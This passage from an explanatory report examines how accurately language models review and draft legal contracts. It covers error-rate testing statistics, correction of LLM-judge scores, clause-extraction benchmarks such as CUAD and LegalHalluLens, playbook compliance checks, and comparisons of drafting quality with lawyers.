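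There is also an economic argument for this standard. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, questions whether AI saves lawyers much time. He hypothesises, in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater cost of verification. Suppose a tool saves two hours on a contract, but a lawyer then spends three minutes checking each of its 41 findings. The checking takes just over two hours, so the tool has saved no time. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% does not help this lawyer, who still has to check every finding. The tool saves time only when the error rate is low enough that the lawyer can stop checking.

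Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that Yuvaraj has no fresh, robust empirical evidence. That is a fair criticism of the claim that the gains usually vanish, but the arithmetic still holds for any task in which checking takes about as long as doing the work.

Scale is another reason to require a low error rate. A model that thousands of firms use can repeat one misunderstanding of a type of clause in all their contracts, whereas a lawyer with the same misunderstanding harms only their own clients. People may also catch fewer of a model's errors. Williams quotes testimony from a representative of pro bono organisations, who said that AI tools are "confidently wrong" and that people see them as more reliable.

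The case for a human baseline is that lawyers make mistakes too, and negligence law requires reasonable care from them, not perfection. If a tool makes fewer serious errors than the lawyer who would otherwise do the work, a client is worse off when the firm refuses to use it. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) found that models identified legal issues in contracts as well as junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers did, and much faster and more cheaply. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), models were correct on up to 92% of decisions about legal invoices, while experienced lawyers were correct on at most 72%.

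Many people also have no lawyer to compare the tool with. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get insufficient help with 92% of their civil legal problems. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time could be better than no help, although its users would have difficulty noticing its errors.

These comparisons do not show that models match lawyers on the errors that matter most. Approving an invoice is a routine decision, and a mistake usually costs little. A model and a lawyer can also be equally accurate but make different mistakes. A tired associate may overlook a carve-out but will rarely invent a case. A better test would give the same contracts to lawyers working with and without the model, and count serious errors separately.

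The result of such a test seems the right standard for errors of interpretation and omission, since nobody gets these close to zero and the client would otherwise face the lawyer's error rate. For invented cases and quotations, the standard should be near zero. A lookup makes that practical, and New York's model court rule, where a judge adopts it, already requires anyone who files a document to ensure that it contains no fabricated material.

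### How many clean results are enough

If a tester checks n items and the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding none in 299 items is just under 5%, so a tester who finds none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.125% with the same confidence takes about 2,395 error-free items. The number of error-free items needed is roughly 3 divided by the target rate, so 100 of them only support a rate below about 3%.

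A system can still pass after an error if the sample is larger. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact method that works for any number of errors. It gives these sample sizes at 95% confidence:

| Errors found | To support fewer than 5% of contracts with an error | To support fewer than 1% of items wrong | To support fewer than 0.125% of items wrong |
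|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 contracts | 299 items | about 2,395 items |
| 1 | 93 contracts | 473 items | about 3,800 items |
| 2 | 124 contracts | 628 items | about 5,000 items |

The tester has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding items until the error rate looks low enough may lead them to pass a bad system. If developers use the errors to improve the system, the next test needs new items.

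The items must also be independent, and 41 findings from the same contract are not, so it is safer to count contracts. If a tester checks all 41 findings in each of 59 independently chosen contracts and finds no errors, the result supports the claim that fewer than 5% of contracts contain an error, regardless of how errors cluster. This takes about as much work as testing for the 0.125% target, because 59 contracts contain 2,419 findings.

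A system must be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that errs in 1% of contracts has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 contracts without an error.

For a system that abstains, only the questions it answers count towards the sample. If it answers 60% of questions, the tester needs about 500 questions to get 299 answers. Trying several confidence thresholds on the same data increases the number of answers needed, because each threshold is another chance to pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% risk by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the tester needs 597 error-free answers instead of 299.

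### When a model does the grading

Checking thousands of items by hand is expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge. The judge makes mistakes of its own, and two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. The share it flags in total is:

> flagged = sensitivity × true error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true error rate)

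Solving for the true error rate gives:

> true error rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of answers, the true error rate is about 5.9% (0.05 / 0.85). Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 are wrong, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 correct answers, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms. This correction for judge error dates from 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They show that uncorrected scores overstate the error rate when errors are rare and understate it when errors are common. For this judge, the change happens at a true error rate of one third.

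The sensitivity and specificity in the example are realistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8% specificity). The researchers calculated the margin of error by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, for the same reason that a contract tester should count contracts.

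The corrected figure is sensitive to small mistakes in these numbers. In the example, the true error rate would be 9.1% if the judge's specificity were 98%, and zero if it were 90%. Lee and colleagues estimate both numbers from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded. In one of their examples, they needed about 200 graded answers to get a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. When errors are rare, most of the human grading should go to correct answers, because false alarms cause most of the uncertainty.

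A judge's raw score can't show that a system meets a target of 0.125%, because a judge with 95% specificity would report 5% errors in a perfect system. A person can correct for this by reading every flagged item and discarding the false alarms. If no real errors remain, the only concern is errors the judge missed. With 90% sensitivity, the required sample grows from about 2,395 to about 2,660 items to allow for these misses, but the person reads only about 130 of them. The sensitivity figure is the weak point, especially for omissions, because measuring it requires comparison with an expert's complete answer.

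### What to report, and when to test again

A low overall error rate can hide frequent errors on important clauses. Yadav and Gurugubelli tested four models on the CUAD contracts. Llama 3.3 70B was the most accurate overall at detecting whether a clause was present, at 89%, but it missed more than half of the clauses in the numeric category, which includes liability caps.

Two other models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B, each got the content wrong in about 52% of the clauses they correctly detected, though this figure is uncertain because nobody checked the LLM judge against experts. The two models tended to err in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 added a condition that was not in the contract in 21% of its content errors, while Qwen3-32B left one out in 24% of its own. A reviewer can compare an added condition with the contract and strike it out, but a missing condition, such as a carve-out, is harder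 to catch because the output contains nothing to check.

A useful test report counts fabrication, misgrounding and omission separately for each important type of clause. Each count needs a large enough sample. If a tester spreads 299 clean findings evenly over 41 clause types, only about seven concern liability caps, and seven clean results only support the claim that the error rate is below 35%.

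The test documents should resemble the firm's own. Williams notes that results on clean text do not carry over to a 500-page scanned record, and a tool tuned to one state's law may fail in another. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee likewise assumes the test items and the later work come from the same distribution. A firm can draw a random sample of its past contracts and have a lawyer write the correct findings before seeing the model's output, which also shows what the model missed. At three minutes per finding, 59 contracts would take the lawyer about 120 hours.

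A large firm can afford to test a tool's error rate itself, but a legal aid office probably can't. Williams objects to leaving this testing to users, because their tests are small and inconsistent and nobody shares the results. He proposes shared benchmarks and testing software that organisations can run on their confidential documents.

A test result also stops being valid when the model changes, and a model can change without being renamed. At the error rates Liu and colleagues measured, the best GPT-4o model would get about four of 300 citations wrong and GPT-5.1 about 20, so even a modest retest would probably reveal a decline of that size. A change in the law is also a reason to retest, because an unchanged tool may keep citing a repealed statute.

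The LLM judge also needs to be recalibrated after an update. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two small models on biology questions. The correction formula's denominator, the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, which is barely better than chance. Fiedler also found a comparison in which using one calibration for both models ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

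Williams raises a more basic objection to using statistics. He argues that each generated document is a particular piece of writing, so a judgement about one output does not generalise to others. Although a 1% error rate doesn't identify which contracts are faulty, a firm can use it to estimate how many faulty contracts to expect if nobody checks them, and so how much checking is worth paying for.

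## Reviewing a contract that already exists

A model reviewing an existing contract usually has the text in its prompt, so a person or a program can check every statement against it. The model looks for a clause and reports if it is missing. If the clause is there, the model quotes it, works out what it requires, and compares that with the terms the client will accept, which companies often keep in a document called a playbook.

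Suppose a model reviews the supplier contract with Clause 9.2 for the customer. Clause 1.1 defines "Fees" as the charges for the services, excluding expenses. The customer paid $230,000 last year, including $30,000 in expenses. The customer's playbook requires a cap of at least twice the annual Fees, with exceptions for deliberate breaches and breaches of confidentiality.

| Step | Correct result | Likely error | Check |
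|---|---|---|---|
| Find the clause | Clause 9.2 caps the Supplier's liability | "The contract has no liability cap" | A second search, preferably with a different model |
| Quote it | All of Clause 9.2 | A quotation that stops before "except" | A program matches the quotation to the contract and displays the whole clause |
| Extract the value | $200,000, but no cap for breaches of confidentiality | $230,000, because the model counted expenses | Look up every defined term and redo the sum |
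| Compare it with the playbook | Fails, because the cap is too low and does not exempt deliberate breaches | "Complies, because the cap has an exception" | A separate yes-or-no question for each condition |

### Finding the clause, or reporting that it is absent

Much of the research on this step uses CUAD, a set of 510 contracts from public filings with the American securities regulator. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ContractEval* that law students with 70 to 100 hours of training, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked the passages that answer each of 41 questions. Tekin (2026) reports in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* that, across the 102 contracts reserved for testing, the annotators found no answer to 2,938 of 4,182 questions (70%).

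A model can therefore go wrong by reporting a clause that isn't there or by missing one that is. Two rates measure this:

> false-acceptance rate = absent clauses reported as present / all absent clauses
>
> false-rejection rate = present clauses reported as absent / all present clauses

In *LegalHalluLens*, published in June 2026, Yadav and Gurugubelli measured both rates on all 510 contracts. They gave four models the full text of each contract, asked for all 41 types of clause at once, and let them mark a clause as not present. Each model did this three times. Some runs failed, leaving 249,252 results, each covering one type of clause in one contract.

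Gemini 3 Flash marked 19.1% of absent clauses as present but missed only 4.5% of the clauses that were there. Llama 3.3 70B marked only 7.7% of absent clauses as present but missed 18.0% of those that were there. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B fell in between, with both error rates at 11% to 13%.

Yadav and Gurugubelli call false acceptances fabrications, but the model may have quoted real text and mislabeled it. For example, a contract may say only that neither party is liable for indirect losses. If a model reports this clause as a liability cap, searching the contract for the quoted words won't reveal the error. A better check is whether the clause states a maximum amount or a formula for one.

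The study's prompt included that test for liability caps, but it also included CUAD's broader definition, under which a deadline for bringing claims counts as a cap. A model that followed the stricter test could miss a passage the annotators had marked, so the prompt may have caused some of the missed caps.

Letting a model answer "not present" helps only if the model uses that answer accurately. *ContractEval* tested 19 models from around mid-2025 on the CUAD test contracts and told them to reply "no related clause" when they found nothing. A compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave this reply for 31% of the clauses that were present, and GPT-4.1 did so for 7%. Gemma 3 4B never gave it wrongly, probably because it quoted something nearly every time, but its F1 score was only 0.19. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of reported clauses that are right) with recall (the share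 of real clauses that the model finds).

Tekin shows that a system set to miss as little as possible can return many passages that don't answer the question. He tested a version of RoBERTa, an older model that scores passages instead of writing answers, and set its thresholds to find 90% of the marked passages in a sample of contracts. It found 82% of the marked passages in the test contracts. It also returned at least one passage for 1,335 of the 2,938 questions with no answer (45.4%), including 19 of the 58 about liability caps. Nearly two thirds of the passages it returned were for questions with no answer. The percentages don't carry over to current language models, but any system tuned this way would give a reviewer the same kind of extra reading.

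For many clause types, the test set also has too few contracts that contain the clause or too few that lack it. Only nine of the 41 types appear in at least 30 contracts and are absent from at least 30. RoBERTa made no false acceptances on governing law, for instance, but only 19 contracts lacked such a clause, so its actual false acceptance rate could be as high as about 17%.

A second search can reduce omissions, especially with a different model. If a reviewer accepted every clause that either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 found, the combined false-rejection rate would be at most Gemini's 4.5%, and lower if GPT-5.2 found any that Gemini missed. The combined false-acceptance rate would be between 19% and 31%. For important clauses, it is often worth accepting that rate to reduce omissions, because omissions are harder for a lawyer to catch than false acceptances.

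### Quoting the clause exactly

A program can check a quotation by searching for it in the contract. If it accepts only an exact match, it will reject accurate quotations because of a line break or a different style of apostrophe. *GRACE* (2026), a project that built a set of questions about Canadian statutes, used a series of looser tests. The program first ignored spacing and formatting, then quotation marks and section notes. It also accepted quotations assembled from separate passages if every piece appeared in the statute. A plain search would have treated these as fabricated, although the model had often just joined the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs, which is a legitimate way to quote a statute.

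Assembled quotations are riskier in contracts. Both pieces of this one appear word for word in Clause 9.2:

> The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the Fees paid in the twelve months before the claim … for losses caused by a breach of Clause 7 (Confidentiality).

The ellipsis replaces the word "except", so the quotation now reads as if the cap applies to the losses that the clause exempts. A program that accepts quotations assembled from separate pieces should show the reviewer the text omitted between them.

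A quotation can also be accurate but too short to fully support a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked fourteen models 222 questions about medical guidelines and told them to support every claim with a verbatim quotation. Only 69% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, matched the source. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but an LLM judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the quotations fully supported 75.6%.

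The missing evidence was usually in sections that Claude Opus 5 had already read. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for further quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. A model that quotes Clause 9.2 only as far as "the claim" makes the same kind of mistake, and an exact search will not catch it. A simple remedy is to have the program display the whole clause and the definitions of any defined terms in it.

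### Extracting the value or the obligation

A model can find and quote the right clause and still misstate it. Yadav and Gurugubelli measured this with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every clause a model correctly detected, the judge compared the model's text with the passage CUAD's annotators had marked. It counted an error if the two differed in an amount, date, party, exception or condition, or in whether something was compulsory.

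| Model | All clauses | Numeric | Obligations and rights | Factual | Dates and periods | Risk Direction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 29.5% | −0.024 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 70.3% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 29.7% | +0.161 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 66.8% | 69.1% | 39.3% | 29.0% | −0.202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 46.9% | 35.1% | −0.190 |

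The numeric group contains five types of clause, including liability caps and minimum purchases. Llama missed more than half of these clauses altogether and correctly reported only 12.1%.

The Risk Direction Index in the last column describes whether a model's errors tend to add conditions or leave them out:

> RDI = (% of errors that add a condition − % of errors that omit one) / 100

For GPT-5.2, 21.0% of the errors added a condition and about 4.9% omitted one, which gives an index of 0.161. The index measures only the difference between these two percentages. A model with 40% additions and 40% omissions among its errors would score zero, as would a model that made neither error. Someone choosing a model also needs both percentages and the overall error rate.

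### What a 52% error rate means

These figures do not show that half of the extracted clauses would mislead a client, because the judge saw the model's answer and the annotators' passage but not the contract. Suppose the annotators had marked Clause 9.2 only up to "the claim" as the liability cap. A model that returned the full clause would fail for adding an exception, although its answer would be better than the reference. If the annotators had marked the full clause, a model that dropped the exception would also fail. Each failure would count as one error, although the second could cost the customer $2.8 million.

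This mismatch may be common, because the prompt told models to include every exception and cross-reference, while the annotators may have marked less. Some of the conditions GPT-5.2 supposedly added may appear elsewhere in the contract.

Between 62% and 71% of the errors concerned scope, a label that the judge's instructions list but do not define. Some scope errors are serious. Yadav and Gurugubelli give the example of a non-compete clause that applies "within 50 miles", which a summary without those words would make much wider. If every scope error were harmless, the remaining errors would affect between 15% and 22% of the detected clauses. The rate of harmful mistakes is therefore probably well below 52%, but lawyers would have to grade a sample of the answers to establish how far below.

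The difference between types of clause is more informative, since the same judge graded all of them and the order hardly varied between models. Part of this difference comes from the strict grading. An expiry date is a single value, while an obligation has a verb, a trigger, exceptions and limits, and a mismatch in any of these counts as an error. Yadav and Gurugubelli also suggest that models replace unusual amounts with familiar ones, such as a $5 million cap. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by changing the amounts in the contracts and checking whether errors increased.

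### Checking the extraction by debate

The debate in which Yadav and Gurugubelli had Gemma 4 check its own extractions is a pipeline of seven steps:

1. Gemma extracts the clauses from the contract.
2. A Skeptic challenges each result with questions suited to the type of clause. For a number, it asks whether the exact value is in the contract or is just a common one. For an obligation, it asks which exceptions are missing.
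3. A Supporter defends the result using only verbatim quotations.
4. If the Skeptic objects in the first round that the extraction took the wrong clause, a Re-extractor goes back to the contract once.
5. If the two still disagree after two rounds, an Arbiter decides, and it keeps the original result unless the evidence against it is strong.
6. A Verifier searches the contract independently and checks whether the passage fits the definition of the clause.
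7. A Judge makes the final decision under two restrictions. It can add a clause only if the Verifier found it and the debaters agreed, and it cannot delete a clause that the Verifier found.

The debate cut false detections on the 120 contracts by 45%, lowering the false-acceptance rate from 15.4% to 8.4%. The false-rejection rate fell only slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%, and errors in the content of real clauses hardly changed.

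It is unclear how much the debate contributed. The Skeptic and the Supporter ended in agreement on 99.94% of the 4,920 decisions, so the Arbiter had only about three disagreements to settle. The Verifier's separate search may account for much of the improvement. Yadav and Gurugubelli did not compare the pipeline with a Verifier alone, or with a debate that used the same questions for every clause. A firm could try the Verifier alone first. The pipeline is unlikely to help much with liability caps, since the false-acceptance rate for numeric clauses fell by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for obligations.

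### A small specialist against larger models

Training a model for extraction is another way to reduce errors. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared five large commercial models with Olava Extract, a small model that their employer, the legal software company Onit, had trained for this task. The test used 24 public contracts in which lawyers had labelled 508 answers across 26 fields, such as the parties, the renewal term and the limits on liability.

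Olava had the highest F1 score, at 0.842, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.820 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.817. GPT-5.4 scored 0.779 but had the highest recall. Judging by the published rates, GPT-5.4 missed fewer of the 508 answers than Olava (about 50 versus 64) but gave about twice as many wrong ones (about 210 versus 103), so Olava would save a reviewer time. Olava cost about 2 cents per contract when it processed all the contracts together, compared with 15 to 46 cents for the other models. A firm can also run Olava on its own computers, which helps keep contracts confidential.

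The result does not establish that Olava is more accurate. Its lead over Gemini is small, and Lincoln and colleagues ran each model once and calculated no margins of error. They also trained Olava on nearly 90,000 examples in the format of the test, but gave the other models instructions without examples. They chose contracts in which a preliminary search had found at least 22 of the 26 fields, so the test barely measures how well the models handle absent clauses.

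On clauses limiting liability, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.933, Olava 0.914 and GPT-5.4 0.720. The best of these scores look hard to reconcile with the error rates of 67% to 74% that *LegalHalluLens* reports for numeric clauses, but much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Lincoln and colleagues accepted an answer if its quotation overlapped with the passage the lawyers marked, so a quotation of Clause 9.2 without the exception would pass. A buyer therefore cannot tell from this score whether a tool preserves carve-outs.

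All the models did badly at finding the annual value of a contract, with F1 scores between 0.250 and 0.476. The figure is often not written in the contract, so the model has to combine several amounts to get it. A safer design would have the model extract each amount with a quotation and leave the arithmetic to a program.

### Comparing the clause with the client's standard

Playbooks are often vague because their authors expect lawyers to fill in the gaps. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 could apply one. The test checked five non-disclosure agreements against 95 guidelines from a company's playbook for such agreements, which made 475 decisions, and the company's legal team verified the correct answers. Given the guidelines and a contract and asked only to judge compliance, GPT-4.1 was right 75.8% of the time, less than the 86.5% it would have scored by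 calling every clause compliant. It flagged many acceptable clauses, and asking it to reason step by step did not help.

PolicyGuard breaks each guideline into small factual questions and a rule for combining the answers. The model answers the questions from the contract, and a program applies the rule. For the customer's playbook, the questions about Clause 9.2 would be:

- Is the cap at least twice the annual Fees? No.
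- Does it exempt breaches of confidentiality? Yes.
- Does it exempt deliberate breaches? No.

The rule requires three yes answers, so the clause fails, and the reviewer can see which terms to negotiate. With this method, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 93.4%, and 97% of its decisions stayed the same across ten runs. Some of the gain needed no special software, since in a separate comparison, adding a more precisely worded rule to the original guideline raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%.

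PolicyGuard's advantage over a stronger model was much smaller. Malik and colleagues gave 40 of the guidelines and four of the contracts to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work. Cowork with Opus 4.6 was right 85.0% of the time, while PolicyGuard with the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.1%, a difference of three or four decisions out of 160.

LegalOn, which sells contract review software, reports similar mistakes by general-purpose models in *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026). According to the company, they confirm that a provision exists without checking the number in it, accept a two-part requirement when the contract meets only one part, or treat a required statement as present because the contract deals with the subject. LegalOn's product came first, but it checked one guideline at a time while its competitors received all of them at once. The ranking therefore doesn't show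 that LegalOn's model is better, though it is consistent with the argument for asking about each requirement separately.

### How the models of late 2026 perform

The strongest current models are newer than those in *LegalHalluLens* and *A Few Good Clauses*. Two organisations have tested them on 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks cover many kinds of legal work. In a public example, the model has to write a report on which of a target company's contracts restrict a change of ownership.

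Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* checks each finished document against its sources and counts material hallucinations, meaning those that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, averaged 0.03 per task on its high setting, or about four across the whole test. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 0.75 on its maximum setting. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, released in September, averaged 1.68, or about 200 in total, yet it met 96.0% of the individual requirements, more than any other model in the top 15. A buyer should ask for both figures, because a thorough report can still contain many false statements.

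Complete success is still rare. The top system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the requirements, but it met all of them without a material hallucination in only 20.8% of tasks. In a separate run, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the requirements and completed 27.1% of tasks. The two sets of results are not comparable because the testing procedures differ, but in both, small failure rates add up quickly over a long task.

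Neither benchmark gives error rates for individual types of clause. Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) comes closer to clause review, with 858 questions about 43 credit agreements, many over 200 pages long. Some questions require the model to trace a defined term or say whether a provision is present. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.2%. The score does not separate inventions from omissions, and some questions ask for a judgement about market practice, on which experts might disagree. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had levelled off, so the test has no results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

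The Harvey results suggest that incomplete work is now a bigger problem than invention for the models that hallucinate least. On its high setting, GPT-6.2 Astra made about one material false statement in every 33 tasks, but it failed 7.5% of the requirements. A firm that uses such a model to review contracts should probably spend more time searching again for clauses and exceptions the model missed than confirming that the ones it quoted exist.

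## Drafting new contract language

A reviewer can check a statement about a contract against the contract itself, but a drafter writing a new clause has only the governing law and what the parties agreed to work from. That agreement is often a page or two of main points, called a term sheet. A clause that matches thousands of real contracts word for word is still a fabrication if these parties never agreed to it.

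A model may also leave out a carve-out, use a capitalised term that the contract never defines, point to the wrong clause number, or use a rule from another country's law. Omissions can be expensive. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, a dispute from long before language models. The contract had no waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits), which led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee for the work.

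### Scoring a clause by its worst defect

*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026), the largest recent test of clause drafting, had four models write clauses of 22 types, from confidentiality to insurance. Each prompt targeted one of 34 failure modes, such as a missing exception or an unenforceable term. Each combination appeared in three settings: contracts between businesses, with consumers and with governments. The models, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were all lightweight and inexpensive to run.

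Each clause received a score from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or likely to end in court) on nine dimensions, including legal soundness, completeness, risk allocation and formal drafting quality. The worst score became the clause's final level:

> final level of clause x = the highest of its nine scores

Suppose a liability cap scores 1 on eight dimensions but 4 on completeness, because it has no carve-out for fraud. Its average is 1.3, which looks almost perfect, but its final level is 4. This seems the right way to grade a contract, because good grammar doesn't make up for a missing exception.

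| Level | Clauses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1: production-ready | 2,120 | 23.9% |
| 2: generally safe | 1,493 | 16.8% |
| 3: ambiguous or risk-prone | 3,222 | 36.3% |
| 4: problematic or potentially unenforceable | 2,027 | 22.9% |
| 5: highly dangerous or likely to be litigated | 7 | under 0.1% |

The counts add up to 8,869, but the paper's results section reports 8,956 outputs. This discrepancy of about 1% is too small to change the overall pattern. A complete set would have been 8,976 outputs, but Qwen failed to produce some clauses.

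GPT-5.4 Nano did best, with 42.6% of its clauses at Level 1 and 12.8% at Level 4 or 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worst, with 9.3% at Level 1 and 27.9% at Level 4 or 5. Consumer contracts had the largest share of Level 4 clauses, at 27.2%, compared with 19.3% for government contracts. This was often because the models wrote broad disclaimers that consumer law may override.

Many of the defective clauses read well. A clause drafted by GPT-5.4 Nano limited a provider's liability to the fees paid but left out exceptions for confidentiality, fraud and intellectual property infringement, much like Clause 9.2 without its carve-out. Other drafts were too vague to settle anything. One provided that disputes "shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", and another chose "applicable law" as the governing law.

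The 22.9% figure comes from prompts that targeted known weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how often these models produce bad clauses in ordinary use. Three language models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) scored each clause, then ranked one another's assessments with the authorship hidden, and the top-ranked assessment became the result. Gemini therefore graded its own clauses as well as its competitors', though it still came last. People reviewed about 10% of the outputs, but Narayanan and Singh don't report how often the reviewers agreed with the models.

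Taking the worst score also magnifies grading mistakes. If a grader had a 3% chance of wrongly giving a flawless clause a 4 on each of the nine dimensions, and these mistakes were independent, about 24% of flawless clauses would be rated Level 4 (1 − 0.97^9). The ranking of the four models is probably more reliable than the percentages.

Narayanan and Singh also did not tie the test to one jurisdiction, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether some clauses are enforceable. They graded clauses on general quality, not on fit with a particular deal, so a sound cap would score well even if the parties had agreed to have no cap.

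They tested no frontier models, which would probably do better. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 60.5% on Harvey's legal tasks and the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86.9%. Those tasks cover far more than drafting, so the gap between the two models could be larger or smaller for clauses alone.

### How models compare with lawyers

*Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*, published by LegalBenchmarks.ai in September 2025, reports a more favourable result. According to LawNext, 13 AI tools and a group of in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience worked on the same 30 tasks, supplied by practising lawyers. The researchers counted a draft as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate, which they judged using automated scoring and expert review.

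The lawyers produced reliable drafts in 56.7% of tasks, and the tools averaged 57%. The best lawyer reached 70% and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%. If both attempted all 30 tasks, they differed by one task (22 against 21). A result of 22 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 88%, so the study can't show which of the two is better.

The human average of 56.7% is also uncertain because it may reflect the work of only two lawyers. The study assessed 450 drafts, or 15 per task, and thirteen tools would leave only two drafts per task for lawyers.

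A program that compares a draft with its sources could catch mistakes like the following, whether a lawyer or a tool makes them. In a task that called for a 10% penalty, every tool wrote 10%, but one lawyer wrote 9%. In another, the drafter had to combine a template, a term sheet, emails and a screenshot. The lawyer copied the company's details completely from the screenshot, but every tool got them wrong or left something out.

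In tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools added explicit warnings to 83% of their drafts, general-purpose tools to 55% and the lawyers to none. One such task involved a penalty clause that a New York court might refuse to enforce. The lawyers' lack of warnings may partly reflect habit, since a lawyer who has to produce a clause may not think to add commentary. The study covered only junior to mid-level drafting, and its models are now more than a year old.

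No one seems to have repeated this comparison with the models of late 2026. The closest newer evidence is about patents. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study in which the economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing who had used the AI assistant. Access to the assistant raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.38 would move a median draft to about the 65th percentile.

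This design is better than a contest between models and lawyers, because firms mostly give lawyers AI rather than replacing them with it. But only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the study, and a patent application, unlike a contract, doesn't have to match a deal with another party.

Contracts that people have drafted and reviewed also contain many errors. *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) reports an analysis by Spellbook, which sells AI contract software. Spellbook has an interest in finding errors, and the percentage depends heavily on what it counts as an error. Even so, a firm that checks a model's drafts should run the same checks on its own drafts.

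### The pull towards standard wording

A model trained on many contracts can guess what a contract of a given kind usually contains. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) measured how good these guesses are, to find out whether models could help courts supply terms missing from signed contracts. Their results also indicate what a model is likely to write when the term sheet doesn't address a point.

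Arbel and Hoffman took 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the SEC in 2026, and removed one important clause from each. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the rest of the contract and a short description of a dispute, then chose which of four outcomes the missing clause required. They were right 87% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Memory of the contracts can't explain this, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did just as well on contracts filed after their training data ended.

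The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market rule, but only 59.8% of the time when it reversed that rule. A model sorted the clauses into these two groups, and Arbel and Hoffman treat the split as suggestive. If every clause fell into one group or the other, the percentages imply that only about 22 of the 119 clauses reversed the rule.

Differences between types of contract fit the same explanation. The models recovered 98% of the hidden clauses in promissory notes, which are highly standardised, but 61% in indemnification provisions, where one side promises to cover some of the other's losses. All six models missed the hidden clause in the same five contracts, and each of those clauses reversed the usual rule. One, in a licence, let the licensee pass on its rights to anyone without asking the licensor.

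In a separate experiment with three contracts, Arbel and Hoffman tested how much the models' answers depended on the contract's text. The models were right 88% of the time with the full contract and 68% with only its title. For an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm, the models did just as well without the contract. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one third from the contract's wording.

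A good guess at what the parties would have agreed may be useful evidence for a court, but a drafter can still ask the parties. The invented liability cap in the earlier example, twelve months' fees, is just the sort of term a model would predict in a supply contract.

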